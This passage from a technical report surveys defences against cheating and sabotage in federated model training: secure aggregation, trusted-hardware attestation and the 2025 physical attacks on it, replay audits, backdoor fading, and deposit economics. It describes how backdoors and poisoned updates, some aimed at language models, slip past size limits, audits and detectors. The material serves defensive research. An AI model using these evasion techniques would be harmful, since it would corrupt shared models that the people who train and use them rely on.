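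Armadillo keeps updates secret from a server that follows the protocol, but doesn't guarantee secrecy if the server breaks the protocol. Ma and colleagues say that some earlier systems claimed protection against a dishonest server without proving that the protection still holds once the size checks are included. In their own settings, they assume that at most 5% of participants are dishonest and 5% drop out.

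Proofs are much better for deterrence than the statistical detectors described earlier, because an honest participant can always shorten its update to fit the limit, however unusual its data are. A failed proof therefore indicates either cheating or faulty software. Two recent designs extend this to other kinds of cheating. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) has participants prove that each pair used matching masks, which would identify B in the example above. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests a type of anonymous signature that shows when one participant has sent several updates.

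Participants can also prove properties of their update other than its size. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), they prove that their model is close to one the server trained on its own clean data and points in a similar direction. This resembles FLTrust, but the server has to send everyone its reference model and the limits on distance and direction, so an attacker knows exactly which models will pass.

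In *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026), participants prove how well their model performs on private test data. The proof hides the test data but not the model. It shows only that the participant calculated the score correctly, so someone who trained on false examples can choose equally false ones for the test.

### Splitting updates between servers

The operator can avoid most of this cryptography by using two servers that don't share what they receive. Each participant splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, and sends one to each server. Hospital A might split 5 into 62 and −57, B might split 2 into −31 and 33, and C might split −1 into 14 and −15. The first server's numbers add up to 45 and the second's to −39. These totals add up to 6, the correct sum, although neither server has received a whole update.

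The servers can also compute jointly on their parts, for example to check an update's length, without putting the update back together. Lycklama and colleagues acknowledge that this is more efficient than proofs to a single server, and name Prio as an example.

It is hard to find two operators that won't collude. If one company runs both servers, its promise to keep them apart is hard to verify. Ma and colleagues consider such isolation rarely realistic, and note that using an outside operator adds engineering work and new risks. Companies that train on phones have consistently used a single server. A consortium of hospitals may be better placed, because two members, or a member and a public authority, could each run a server. But the members would have to be sure that neither operator would pass on its half.

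The same arithmetic can help control the operator. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the server sees the updates but must publish a masked record of the training. Anyone can use the record to check which updates the server rejected and whether it added up the others correctly. The record could also help a participant accused of cheating.

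### Hardware that proves which program ran

A trusted execution environment offers a third solution. The server's program can examine every update individually, while the chip encrypts the program's memory so that the operator can't read it. Any aggregation rule or detector could run there at close to normal speed.

Participants need to know that the right program is running before they send anything. They find out through remote attestation:

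1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When a program starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of it.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key.
4. The participant checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published program.

Daly and colleagues describe how Google applies this to Gboard. Google publishes the permitted programs in a public log. A phone checks the log, encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process them. A separate service, also running on secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to a chip that proves it is running one of those programs. The key expires after a set time.

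The change also made training easier. For the Japanese model, Google collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days, more than twice as many as in the entire earlier run. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and people typed about as well with it.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on this hardware. In all three, the attacker plugs a small device in between a computer's memory and its main board.

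The WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks exploit a shortcut in memory encryption. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker records the encrypted traffic, notices repetitions and gradually compiles a dictionary of what they mean. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same piece of memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through the second one.

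These attacks don't require expensive equipment. The Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. The equipment for TEE.fail costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail was the first of these attacks to work on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. It extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's technology, in some cases from fully updated machines. The TEE.fail researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors.

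Stealing an attestation key is worse than stealing some data, because the thief can then sign a fingerprint for any program. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the researchers forged a certificate with nonsensical fingerprints, and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A participant couldn't tell that the promised program wasn't running.

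Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's protection still does not cover such physical attacks. According to the forum post, AMD takes the same position, and neither company plans a fix. *TEE Anchor* explains that a real solution requires new hardware, and suggests that organisations vouch for their machines in the meantime. It adds that guarded data centres are safer because an attacker has to reach the machine.

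How much secure hardware helps depends on who owns the machine. A guarded building protects Gboard users from outsiders, but the hardware is supposed to keep out Google, which controls the building. Users therefore still have to trust Google not to open its own servers, although doing so secretly would be much harder than reading a database. Secure hardware is poor evidence that a participant trained honestly on their own computer, because they have the machine at home and can take as long as they need to tamper with it. This is a particular problem if the participant is anonymous and has money at stake.

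Attackers may not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret that one generation of AMD's server chips uses to derive its attestation keys.

### What a size limit lets through

Most of the proof systems check only the size of an update, so their value depends on how many attacks a size limit stops. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with two image models, using rounds of 30 and 40 participants. Without a limit, one dishonest participant could plant a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update by a factor of 30 or 100. Limiting the update's length prevented this, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it.

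The same participant could also try again in every round. Without a limit, these repeated attempts kept the backdoor's success rate above 95% on one task and 80% on the other. A strict enough limit stopped the backdoor with hardly any loss of normal accuracy, as long as it affected common inputs such as an ordinary handwritten 7, because the honest participants had plenty of those and kept correcting the model.

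The limit was much less effective against backdoors involving rare inputs, such as a 7 with a bar through it or aeroplanes in one airline's colours, because honest updates do little to correct the model's behaviour on them. If ten participants may each send an update of up to length 1, a dishonest one can move the average by at most 0.1 per round, but over 50 rounds without opposition this can add up to 5.

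An update can also be harmful or worthless without being large. Training on false data often produces updates of normal size, and so does the attack by Baruch and colleagues, which hides small deviations in the normal variation among honest updates. A free-rider's update of zero passes every size limit. To detect such updates, the server would need to know how the participant computed them, for instance through a private replay of the training.

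### What differential privacy adds

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates but publishes their exact sum, which is all that Shrikanth and colleagues needed. Differential privacy limits what the sum, or the finished model, can reveal. It compares two datasets that differ only in one participant's data and requires, for every possible result:

P(result with the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result with the second) + δ

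Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 1% chance with one dataset can have at most a 2.7% chance with the other, so someone who sees the result can learn little about that participant.

To protect privacy, the system caps the size of each update and adds random noise to the sum. If the participants don't trust the server to add the noise, each can add some before sending its update. Sabater and colleagues point out that if each participant has to protect its update on its own, the error grows by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of participants, or about 100 for 10,000 participants. Masks avoid most of this loss. Each participant adds a small amount of noise along with large masks that cancel out when the updates are summed, so the sum contains little more noise than if a trusted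 party had added it. If some participants secretly leave out their share of the noise, the honest ones have to add more to compensate.

Noise reduces accuracy, especially in small groups, because hiding one participant takes about as much noise in a group of five as in a group of thousands. For an English model, Google added noise with a standard deviation of 5.16 times the cap on an update's size. Averaged over 6,500 phones, this noise shifts each parameter by about 0.0008 times the cap. With five hospitals, the shift would be slightly more than the cap, too large for the model to learn from the updates. In an industrial project with five members, Kuehne-Schlinkert found that noise meant to hide whole participants made training fail.

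Even protecting single records can have serious drawbacks. Kuehne-Schlinkert trained a model on 10,000 hospital records in one place and measured how well an attacker could tell whether a given record was among them. A score of 0.5 means the attacker did no better than guessing.

| Protection | Accuracy | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.79 |
| ε = 8 | 42% | 0.55 |
| ε = 1 | 21% | 0.52 |

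Differential privacy also limits sabotage, because its formula applies to any result, including a model with a backdoor. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a backdoor that has a 1% chance of appearing when a participant is honest has at most a 2.7% chance when that participant cheats. This requires the guarantee to cover everything the participant sends, not just one record, and the cap on update size to be one that a dishonest participant can't skip. A size proof or secure hardware can enforce the cap. The protection weakens quickly as more participants collude. With five attackers, the limit on the same backdoor is 1% × e⁵, or 148%, so the guarantee no longer restricts them.

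A privacy guarantee strong enough to stop one participant from teaching the model a rare backdoor also stops the model from learning anything else that only one participant knows. For example, a hospital with rare cases would keep its privacy, but the shared model would learn almost nothing from its patients.

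## Verifying local training by random audit

To catch false updates that pass a size limit, an auditor can repeat the participant's computation and compare the results. Repeating everything would take at least as much work as the training itself, so the auditor repeats only a random sample, in this order:

1. The participant trains and publishes a commitment to its data and its results.
2. A random draw selects the steps to audit.
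3. The auditor repeats these steps from the same starting point, with the same data.
4. The auditor compares its results with those the participant committed to.

A participant that knew in advance which steps would be sampled could do the work for only those steps. If it could change its answers after the sample was drawn, it could do any missing work for those steps then.

The commitment can be very short. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The participant calculates a fingerprint for each step's record, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, which it publishes. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Later, to reveal one of 1,024 steps, the participant sends that step's record and ten other fingerprints, from which the auditor can recalculate the published one.

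### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replaying parts of training to check hired workers and to settle who trained a model. The trainer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which examples it used in each step. A verifier loads one saved version, repeats the steps up to the next, and accepts the record if its result is within a fixed tolerance of that next version. To save work, the verifier checks only the few largest updates in each pass through the data, because honest updates tend to be small and the researchers expected forgers who took shortcuts to leave large jumps.

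*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) challenged the method within months. All seven of the original researchers then co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which found that the earlier attack worked only with certain settings, but that the method had two more basic weaknesses. The tolerance is fixed, so the replay will match any forged record whose steps are all much smaller than it. The verifier also predictably checks the largest updates, which lets a forger do real work for those and invent the rest.

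Drawing the sample at random after the commitment removes the second weakness. To address the first, Fang and colleagues made the tolerance proportional to the size of the update, which stopped all the attacks known at the time. But nobody has proved how tight the tolerance should be to block forgeries without rejecting honest work.

Storage is another problem, because the trainer has to keep many copies of the model. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific work, uses a single fingerprint to commit to all the copies from one pass through the data, then keeps only those drawn for checking.

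Audits also reveal data to the verifier. Jia and colleagues let a trainer publish fingerprints of its private examples and show the examples only when the verifier asks for them. But if each audit covers a random 5% of the examples, 20 audits will reveal about 64% of them (1 − 0.95²⁰), which a hospital would be unlikely to accept.

### Why honest replays differ

Two honest participants can get different results from the same training step because their computers may add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the order matter. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of every number. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

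Real processors keep more digits, but training involves an enormous number of additions. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that different types of graphics processor divide these sums among their computing units differently. Memory delays can also change the order of the additions. The small rounding differences add up, and the two computers end up with different trained models.

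One solution is to make the replay exact. The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the intermediate results. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that another processor might round it the other way, the trainer records its choice and the auditor copies it. This method gave identical results on three types of graphics processor, for models of up to 117 million parameters.

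Exact results make disputes easy to settle. If the auditor's final fingerprint differs from the trainer's, the two compare earlier fingerprints to find the first saved version where the fingerprints differ. For 1,000 saved versions, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then repeats only the computation between that version and the one before it, and can rule against either party, which protects an honest participant from a false accusation. The auditor in this scheme still has to repeat the whole training run.

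The alternative is to measure how much honest results differ and allow for it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this on ten graphics processors, for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. It caught every attack in its tests, and the audits added 14.3% to the amount of computation. It wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work when the settings stayed the same, and up to 1.1% when they changed. If the 0.5% rate applied to every check, an honest trainer who went through 20 checks would have almost a one-in-ten chance of failing at least one.

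OVIG doesn't keep the data private during an audit, so it would suit a project like Covenant-72B, which trains on public text, better than it would suit a group of hospitals.

### Replaying a step without seeing the data

In September 2026, several of the same researchers presented *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a version for private data. A committee repeats the training step using secure multi-party computation. As in the two-server method described earlier, each member holds one random-looking part of the data.

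Before training, each participant locks up a deposit and commits to the examples it will use. In each round, it calculates its update, publishes a commitment to it and sends the committee the update in parts. After the committee has checked every update against its commitment, a random draw selects some updates for replay. Each participant whose update is selected also sends its training examples in parts, and the committee checks that they belong to the data it committed to. Updates that pass go on to secure aggregation. A participant whose update fails loses its deposit, and the other participants learn only that it failed.

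Encrypted computation rounds numbers differently from a graphics processor, so the committee needs a tolerance. Beforehand, it runs some honest steps both ways and records how much the results differ for each parameter. Suppose the median difference was never above 0.001 and the largest never above 0.01. With a safety factor of 3, the limits are 0.003 for the median and 0.03 for the largest difference. A participant who shifts a single parameter by 0.05 exceeds the limit on the largest difference, and one who shifts every parameter by 0.004 exceeds the limit on the median. OPFL sets about 20 limits between the smallest and largest differences, and a second set for differences relative to the size of the values.

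These limits are reliable only with enough honest steps. With 20 steps, OPFL wrongly rejected 32.4% of honest updates from the language model BERT when the texts were longer than those used to set the limits. With 50 steps it rejected 4.1%, and with 100 it rejected none.

Su and colleagues tested three models with up to 600 million parameters, but trained only small additions to the two that were language models. The attackers sent old updates again, reversed or enlarged them, or swapped the labels. None of the attacks succeeded, and OPFL rejected no honest updates. In a harder test, attackers who knew the limits looked for a change that would turn one correct prediction into a wrong one. They never succeeded against OPFL, but against a simple cap on the update's length they succeeded in up to 90.5% of attempts on the smallest model and 7% on the largest.

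The absence of false rejections is encouraging, but the main test included only about 1,600 honest steps per model. If honest steps were rejected 0.1% of the time, a test of that size would still show no false rejections about one time in five. At that rate, an honest participant audited 100 times would have almost a 10% chance of failing at least once.

### What a low audit rate can catch

In all of these attack tests, the committee audited every false update. In normal use it would audit only a few. If it audits each update with probability a, and a participant sends m false ones, the chance of catching at least one is:

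1 − (1 − a)^m

The table combines this with the time that Su and colleagues estimate for 5,000 updates to a small image model.

| Share of updates audited | Estimated time | Chance of catching 1 false update | 10 false updates | 100 false updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,920 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 192 seconds | 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 96 seconds | 5% | 40% | 99% |
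| 1% | 19 seconds | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Random audits work well against free-riders, who save little unless they cheat often, but are much weaker against a saboteur who needs only one round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor with a single update late in training. At an audit rate of 1%, such an update would get through 99 times out of 100, so only a very large penalty would deter it.

At the 1% audit rate, OPFL is about 98.6 times as fast as encrypting all of the training, and 625 times as fast as a method based on zero-knowledge proofs. The first figure mostly follows from the audit rate, since repeating 1% of the steps takes about 1% of the time. The model had only 61,700 parameters, and each of the five participants trained on one example per round. The estimate also leaves out communication and commitments. Participants have to send every update to the committee in parts, whether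 or not it is audited, so a lower audit rate doesn't reduce the amount of communication, which could be considerable for a large language model.

OPFL also assumes that most committee members are honest and that each participant takes only one training step per round, unlike in federated averaging. Su and colleagues say participants could commit to the result of each step so that the committee could audit any step, but they didn't test this.

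OPFL's most important limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that it shows that a participant performed the computation, not that its data were honest. In the test with swapped labels, the attacker had committed to correct labels but trained on false ones, so the replay didn't match. Had it committed to the false labels from the start, the replay would have matched and the update would have passed. The three participants who weakened a language model's safety in the experiment by Ye and colleagues could have passed every audit by committing from the start to the data they trained on.

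The commitment at least prevents participants from choosing new false data as they go along. An auditor can check the examples themselves only if the organisers assign the data, as in Covenant-72B.

### Combining audits with fading backdoors

Random audits deter a saboteur more if it has to cheat repeatedly. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, July 2026) describes a design that relies on honest training gradually overwriting a backdoor. The model's owner picks one trainer at random for each step, so attackers can't choose when to act.

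A backdoor disappears after enough honest steps in a row. Suppose it survives five honest steps but not six, and half of the trainers are malicious. Waiting for it to disappear is then like tossing a coin until it lands heads six times in a row, which takes 126 tosses on average. If p is the chance of picking a malicious trainer, q the chance of picking an honest one, and r the number of honest steps needed in a row, the average wait is:

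(1 − q^r) / (p × q^r)

In the researchers' experiment, a backdoor in an image model took two malicious steps to plant and survived 27 honest ones. The formula shows how much then depends on the malicious share:

| Malicious share of steps | Average wait for 28 honest steps in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 537 million steps |
| 20% | About 2,600 steps |
| 10% | 181 steps |
| 1% | 32 steps |

Fading alone is useless if half of the steps are malicious, but it works quickly if few are. The audits are meant to lower that share. The owner checks 10% of the steps and catches 90% of the malicious ones it checks. Each time it catches a trainer, it rejects the update and cuts that trainer's weight in the random draw by a fifth.

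Seddik and colleagues tested this with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, over 10,000 steps. The backdoor worked 99.52% of the time with fading alone, and adding audits reduced this to 7.20%. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 80% with the audits, which added 2.76% to the computing time.

This result is hard to reconcile with the published settings. If half of the 10,000 steps are malicious and the owner catches 9% of those, that is 450 catches, or nine for each malicious trainer. Cutting a trainer's weight by a fifth nine times leaves 13% of the original, so the malicious half would still do about 12% of the steps. The actual share would be higher, because trainers with less weight get fewer turns and so the owner catches them less often. By the study's own formulas, the backdoor should still work most of the time. In a shorter test of 1,000 steps with the same audits, it stayed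 close to full strength when half of the trainers were malicious. The defence may well work in the long run, but the 7.20% figure is probably not reliable enough for planning.

The low overhead also depends on the checker matching the speed and accuracy reported for an earlier method, which takes 30% as long as the training step it checks. The researchers used those figures to simulate the checker. Repeating a tenth of the steps in full would add about 10%, and repeating them under encryption would add far more.

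Two other assumptions rarely hold in federated training. The first is that trainers work one at a time. In a consortium, every member usually takes part in every round, so a single dishonest member prevents any run of honest rounds. Averaging dilutes that member's update, but the formula doesn't cover diluted updates.

The second assumption is that attackers don't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could wait until the last few steps, when no honest training would follow to remove the backdoor. A project that announces its schedule reveals this. The owner could have trusted machines do the final steps. In this experiment 28 steps would have been enough, but backdoors in language models can survive much more training than that.

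Attackers must also be unable to regain their full weight by returning under new names. This design has trainers use shared data that the owner can inspect, so it has the same difficulty with private data as OVIG.

### Checking a model split into stages

Replay is less suitable when each machine holds only one stage of the model. *SENTINEL* rejects random sampling for this layout because some attacks ruin the training within a few steps, before an audit is likely to catch them. Having a second machine repeat all the work catches everything but halves the training speed.

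SENTINEL instead places trusted verifier nodes between the stages to check everything that passes through. In each training step, a stage sends its intermediate results, called activations, forward to the next stage. Gradients then travel back through the stages and are used to update them. The verifier keeps running averages of the activations and gradients, and measures how far each machine's values are from these averages in four ways, such as the average difference and the share of values with the opposite sign.

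The limit depends on how much the distances have varied recently. Suppose the median distance over the last 100 steps was 10 and the middle half of the distances lay between 9 and 11, a range of 2. Multiplying that range by the usual factor of 1.5 gives a limit of 3, so the verifier flags any distance of 7 or less, or 13 or more. Five flags lead to a ban, but a machine can remove a flag by completing 100 clean steps. The verifiers also warn later stages about corrupted input, so that honest machines aren't blamed for passing it on.

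The main tests used a 600-million-parameter language model on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. The F1 score for detection was above 90% for 16 of 24 attacks.

| Attack | Detection score | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
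| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients altered within their normal variation | 88% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| 1% of gradient signs reversed at random | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL missed all four attacks that only reversed the signs of gradients. Gradients are much smaller numbers than activations, so reversing some of them barely changes the distance from the average. The researchers argue that an attack too weak to detect can't do much harm, and they prove that the possible damage shrinks with the tolerance. But the harm isn't negligible, since a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 makes the model's perplexity about 19% higher, which a saboteur might consider a success.

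Scores were lower in harder tests. They fell between 87% and 90% when 37.5% of the machines were malicious and several attacks ran at once. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the score was 80%, and almost a third of the malicious machines were not caught. False accusations were common in some tests. About one in six accused machines was honest in one of the tests with several attacks at once, as were five out of eight in a test of delayed activations on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. An honest machine that is banned loses its place in the run, but on this evidence a ban shouldn't also cost the owner a deposit.

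SENTINEL requires more trust than may suit an open project. The organisers have to run the verifiers and the first and last stages, and fewer than half of the machines in any other stage can be malicious. All machines must be honest for the first 1,000 steps, while the verifiers establish a baseline for normal behaviour. The researchers say that organisers often start a run on their own machines anyway, and that verifiers need only cheap processors.

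It is also designed to catch attacks that disrupt training, and the researchers leave backdoors out of its scope. In the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, the participant who planted a backdoor from the second of four slices did not visibly disrupt training.

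## Deposits, payments and penalties

Random audits deter cheating only if those caught face consequences, such as losing a deposit or payment, losing their contract or being publicly exposed.

### How large the penalty has to be

By the deterrence formula given earlier, cheating loses money on average when P × L exceeds (1 − P) × G, where P is the chance of detection, L the loss if the cheating comes to light and G the gain if it doesn't. Dividing both sides by P × G gives:

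L / G > (1 − P) / P

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this condition to a provider that clients pay to fine-tune a language model. The auditor repeats 10 of the 200 training steps, chosen at random. A single false step has a 5% chance of being checked, so the penalty must exceed 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times the gain.

| False steps out of 200 | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | If the cheat keeps the gain when caught | Steps to check for a 90% chance |
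|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 × gain | 20 × gain | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 3.38 × gain | 4.38 × gain | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 1.45 × gain | 2.45 × gain | 41 |

A free-rider gains more by skipping more steps. If each skipped step saves $1, the three penalties come to $19, $16.90 and $14.50, so a penalty of $20 is enough in all three cases. A saboteur, however, may need only one false step. If that step is worth $10,000 to them, the penalty has to exceed $190,000.

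The auditor can try to raise P by concentrating on steps that look unusual. In tests by Xia and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model, the steps selected for extra checks included 9 of the 15 with a manipulated learning rate but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates, so this targeting would do little against free-riders.

The condition assumes that participants care only about their average profit, that they cheat once, and that the organiser can collect the penalty. Xia and colleagues calculated their ratios without setting up deposits or measuring whether penalties change anybody's behaviour, so the ratios are not evidence of deterrence.

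### Deposits and one-off sabotage

Su and colleagues calculated a deposit for OPFL, their system for replaying private training steps. They consider a participant who skips 100 of 1,000 rounds, and set the value of the saved computation to 1. They also allow for a 1% chance that an honest participant fails an audit at some point in the run. The deposit is:

deposit = 1.1 / (P − 0.01)

The formula subtracts 0.01 because false positives weaken any detector's deterrent effect. The factor of 1.1 makes the expected loss 10% larger than the gain.

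If the committee audits 10% of updates, it is almost certain to catch at least one of the 100 skipped rounds, and the deposit is 1.11. At an audit rate of 5%, the deposit is 1.12. At 1%, the probability P of catching at least one falls to 63%, and the deposit rises to 1.76. Lowering the audit rate from 10% to 1% therefore cuts the number of replays by 90% but raises the deposit by only 59%.

For a participant who cheats in a single round, P is 1% at the lowest audit rate, so the denominator is zero and no finite deposit is large enough. This is partly because the formula cautiously ignores the chance that a cheat also wrongly fails an audit in one of its honest rounds. With that chance included, a cheat is 0.99 percentage points more likely to fail an audit than an honest participant, and the deposit has to be about 111 times the gain.

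The deposit of 1.76 is enough to deter a free-rider from skipping one round, since it is 176 times what the free-rider would save. But deterring a saboteur who values a backdoor at $50,000 would take a deposit of more than $5 million. Every participant would have to lock up that much, because the organiser doesn't know in advance who the saboteur is. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may bring benefits beyond saved computation, and that these are hard to quantify. They suggest choosing the deposit conservatively.

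Deposits are therefore a poor defence against one-off sabotage, unless the organiser can ensure that a single false update is not enough to succeed. The limits on update size tested by Lycklama and colleagues help with this. If a limit forces the attacker to send 50 false updates, a 1% audit rate catches at least one about 40% of the time, and the penalty only has to exceed about 1.5 times the gain. The organiser can also audit more often in the final rounds, when a backdoor is easiest to plant. Auditing 1% of updates in the first 950 of 1,000 rounds and half in the last 50 raises the average audit rate to only about 3.5%. An attacker could respond by acting earlier, but honest updates would then have more time to overwrite the backdoor.

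None of this helps against a participant who committed to false data before training began, since a replay of its work will match.

### When a fine takes only part of the deposit

A penalty large enough to deter cheating in a single round may be too small to deter it over many rounds. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies providers who answer queries with a language model and can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. The paper covers inference rather than training, but the same reasoning applies to any deposit that shrinks with each fine.

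Suppose a provider deposits $50 and saves $1 per round by cheating. The organiser audits 10% of rounds and takes 20% of the current deposit whenever it finds cheating. The expected fine is 10% × $10 = $1 per round, which cancels the saving. But each fine shrinks the deposit, which lowers the expected fine for later rounds. After one fine, the deposit is $40 and the expected fine is $0.80, while cheating still saves $1.

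Shang and colleagues estimate that three existing services pass the one-round test but would let a provider that cheats persistently earn about 1.5% to 8% more than an honest one. Confiscating the whole deposit and ending the relationship removes that advantage, and requiring the provider to top up the deposit before continuing should too.

Full confiscation is harder on honest participants when an audit wrongly flags them. If the deposit is $1,000 and an honest participant has a 1% chance of losing it, taking part costs them $10 on average, plus the cost of having the money locked up. The organiser has to pay at least that much more, or honest participants will stay away.

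### Cheats who fear exposure

Cryptographers traditionally design protocols to withstand either the honest-but-curious party described earlier or a party who may do anything at all. Protecting against the second takes a lot of computation and communication. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced an opponent in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but not if it is likely to get caught. They had in mind companies and institutions for which the embarrassment and bad press would be too damaging.

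A protocol against covert adversaries has a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If a way of cheating would succeed with probability q, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε × q. A cheater who escapes detection may still learn private data or falsify the result.

Accepting this risk makes the protocol much more efficient. In the construction by Aumann and Lindell, one party prepares an encrypted version of the computation that both will run. It could hide an error in that version, so it has to prepare several. The other party opens and checks all but one, chosen at random, and uses the remaining one. With three versions, a single false one goes undetected a third of the time. Another safeguard splits each input into random parts. With three versions and three parts, the deterrence factor is 1/2, and with ten of each it is about 0.9.

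Aumann and Lindell also define a stricter form of security, in which a cheat who gets caught learns nothing. They compare the weaker form to letting bank robbers keep the money. At a deterrence factor of 1/2, the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating under the strict form, and twice that gain under the weaker one. In federated training, this is a reason to audit updates before averaging them, as OPFL does, so that a saboteur who gets caught achieves nothing. A malicious update that the server discovers a week later may already have damaged the model.

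For the threat of exposure to deter cheating, the accuser must also be able to convince others. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that an honest party who detects cheating receives a certificate it can show to a judge. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. The same properties would be useful when confiscating deposits, because the organiser may profit from accusing people.

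### Contracts and reputation

The covert adversary model plausibly describes a hospital or a bank, and the projects that Kuo and colleagues asked about already rely on contracts. A contract can hold a member liable for a backdoor discovered a year after training, long after the organiser has returned the deposit. It also gives the accused member a chance to respond before paying.

The prospect of future cooperation also acts as a deposit. Suppose a hospital gains $100,000 a year from a consortium and would lose five years of membership if caught cheating. At a 5% chance of detection, this $500,000 loss deters any cheating worth less than about $26,000. The hospital's standing with other partners may be worth more, but is harder to estimate.

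Some systems give each member a reputation score based on past contributions and use it to set rewards. *COSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) describes such schemes as one of the main types of incentive in federated training. The scores work well for identifying members who are habitually careless or lazy. They are less useful against a saboteur, who can earn a good score through honest work and then send one false update before the score falls.

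Penalties can be too harsh as well as too weak. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, derive two thresholds for the strength of penalties between organisations. Below the lower one, members profit from harmful behaviour. Above the upper one, they also avoid harmless cooperation, such as forming groups or sharing data, because it might look suspicious. Members may then leave, and each departure can make membership less attractive to the rest. These results come from a simplified model, simulations and one experiment with pictures of clothing, so they are more useful as a warning about excessive penalties than as a guide to setting a fine.

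### Paying only for updates that pass a test

An organiser can also reward good updates instead of punishing bad ones. In the scheme by Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, the server tests each participant's model on 200 private examples. It pays a reward R if the loss is below a threshold, and otherwise pays nothing and discards the update. Taking part costs each participant C. If an honest model passes with probability h and a poisoned one with probability m, the expected profits are:

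honest: h × R − C

poisoned: m × R − C

Honest participation is profitable if the payment R exceeds C / h, where C is the cost of taking part and h is the probability that an honest participant passes the test. With R = 10, C = 2 and h close to 1, the profit is about 8. An attacker who trains on swapped labels produces a model that fails the test, so the attacker's probability of passing, m, is close to 0 and the attacker loses about 2. The proof is this comparison, and it assumes that the test detects poisoned models and that participants want only the payment.

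In the experiments, half of the 100 participants swapped labels. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 96.7%, compared with 43.5% for plain averaging. This result shows that the test filters out bad updates. It doesn't show that the payments deter anyone, because the simulated attackers kept attacking however much money they lost. Honest participants' reported profits, between 7.56 and 7.79, imply that about 2% to 4% of their updates went unpaid.

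The payment rule would also reward free-riders. The server tests the participant's whole model, not how much it has improved. Once the shared model is good enough to pass, a participant can send it back unchanged, save the cost of training and earn 10 instead of 8. The published threshold is a loss of 2.5. With the usual loss function and ten categories, a model that assigns every category equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so even an untrained model could pass. Paying for improvement would fix this flaw but bring back the problems of contribution scores.

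Kim and colleagues treat it as a general problem that members whose income depends on a measure will work to improve their scores on it, which may not make the model more useful. They recommend combining public tests with private ones and focusing audits on the members who could gain most by manipulating their scores.

A backdoor passes the test, and Commey and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. A participant who would give up an honest profit of 8 and lose another 2 by attacking will still attack if a competitor offers more than 10. Someone who wants to ruin the model for political or personal reasons may not respond to any payment the organiser can afford. Against such people, the server still needs aggregation rules and tests that work whatever the attacker's motive.

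Xie and colleagues' scheme also pays participants to watch the model. Before each round of training, participants test the shared model on their own examples and raise an alarm if it seems poisoned. Their share of the total reward depends on how much data they contribute and how reliable their alarms are. This gives them a reason to report truthfully, which earlier schemes assumed they would.

### Making competitors report honestly

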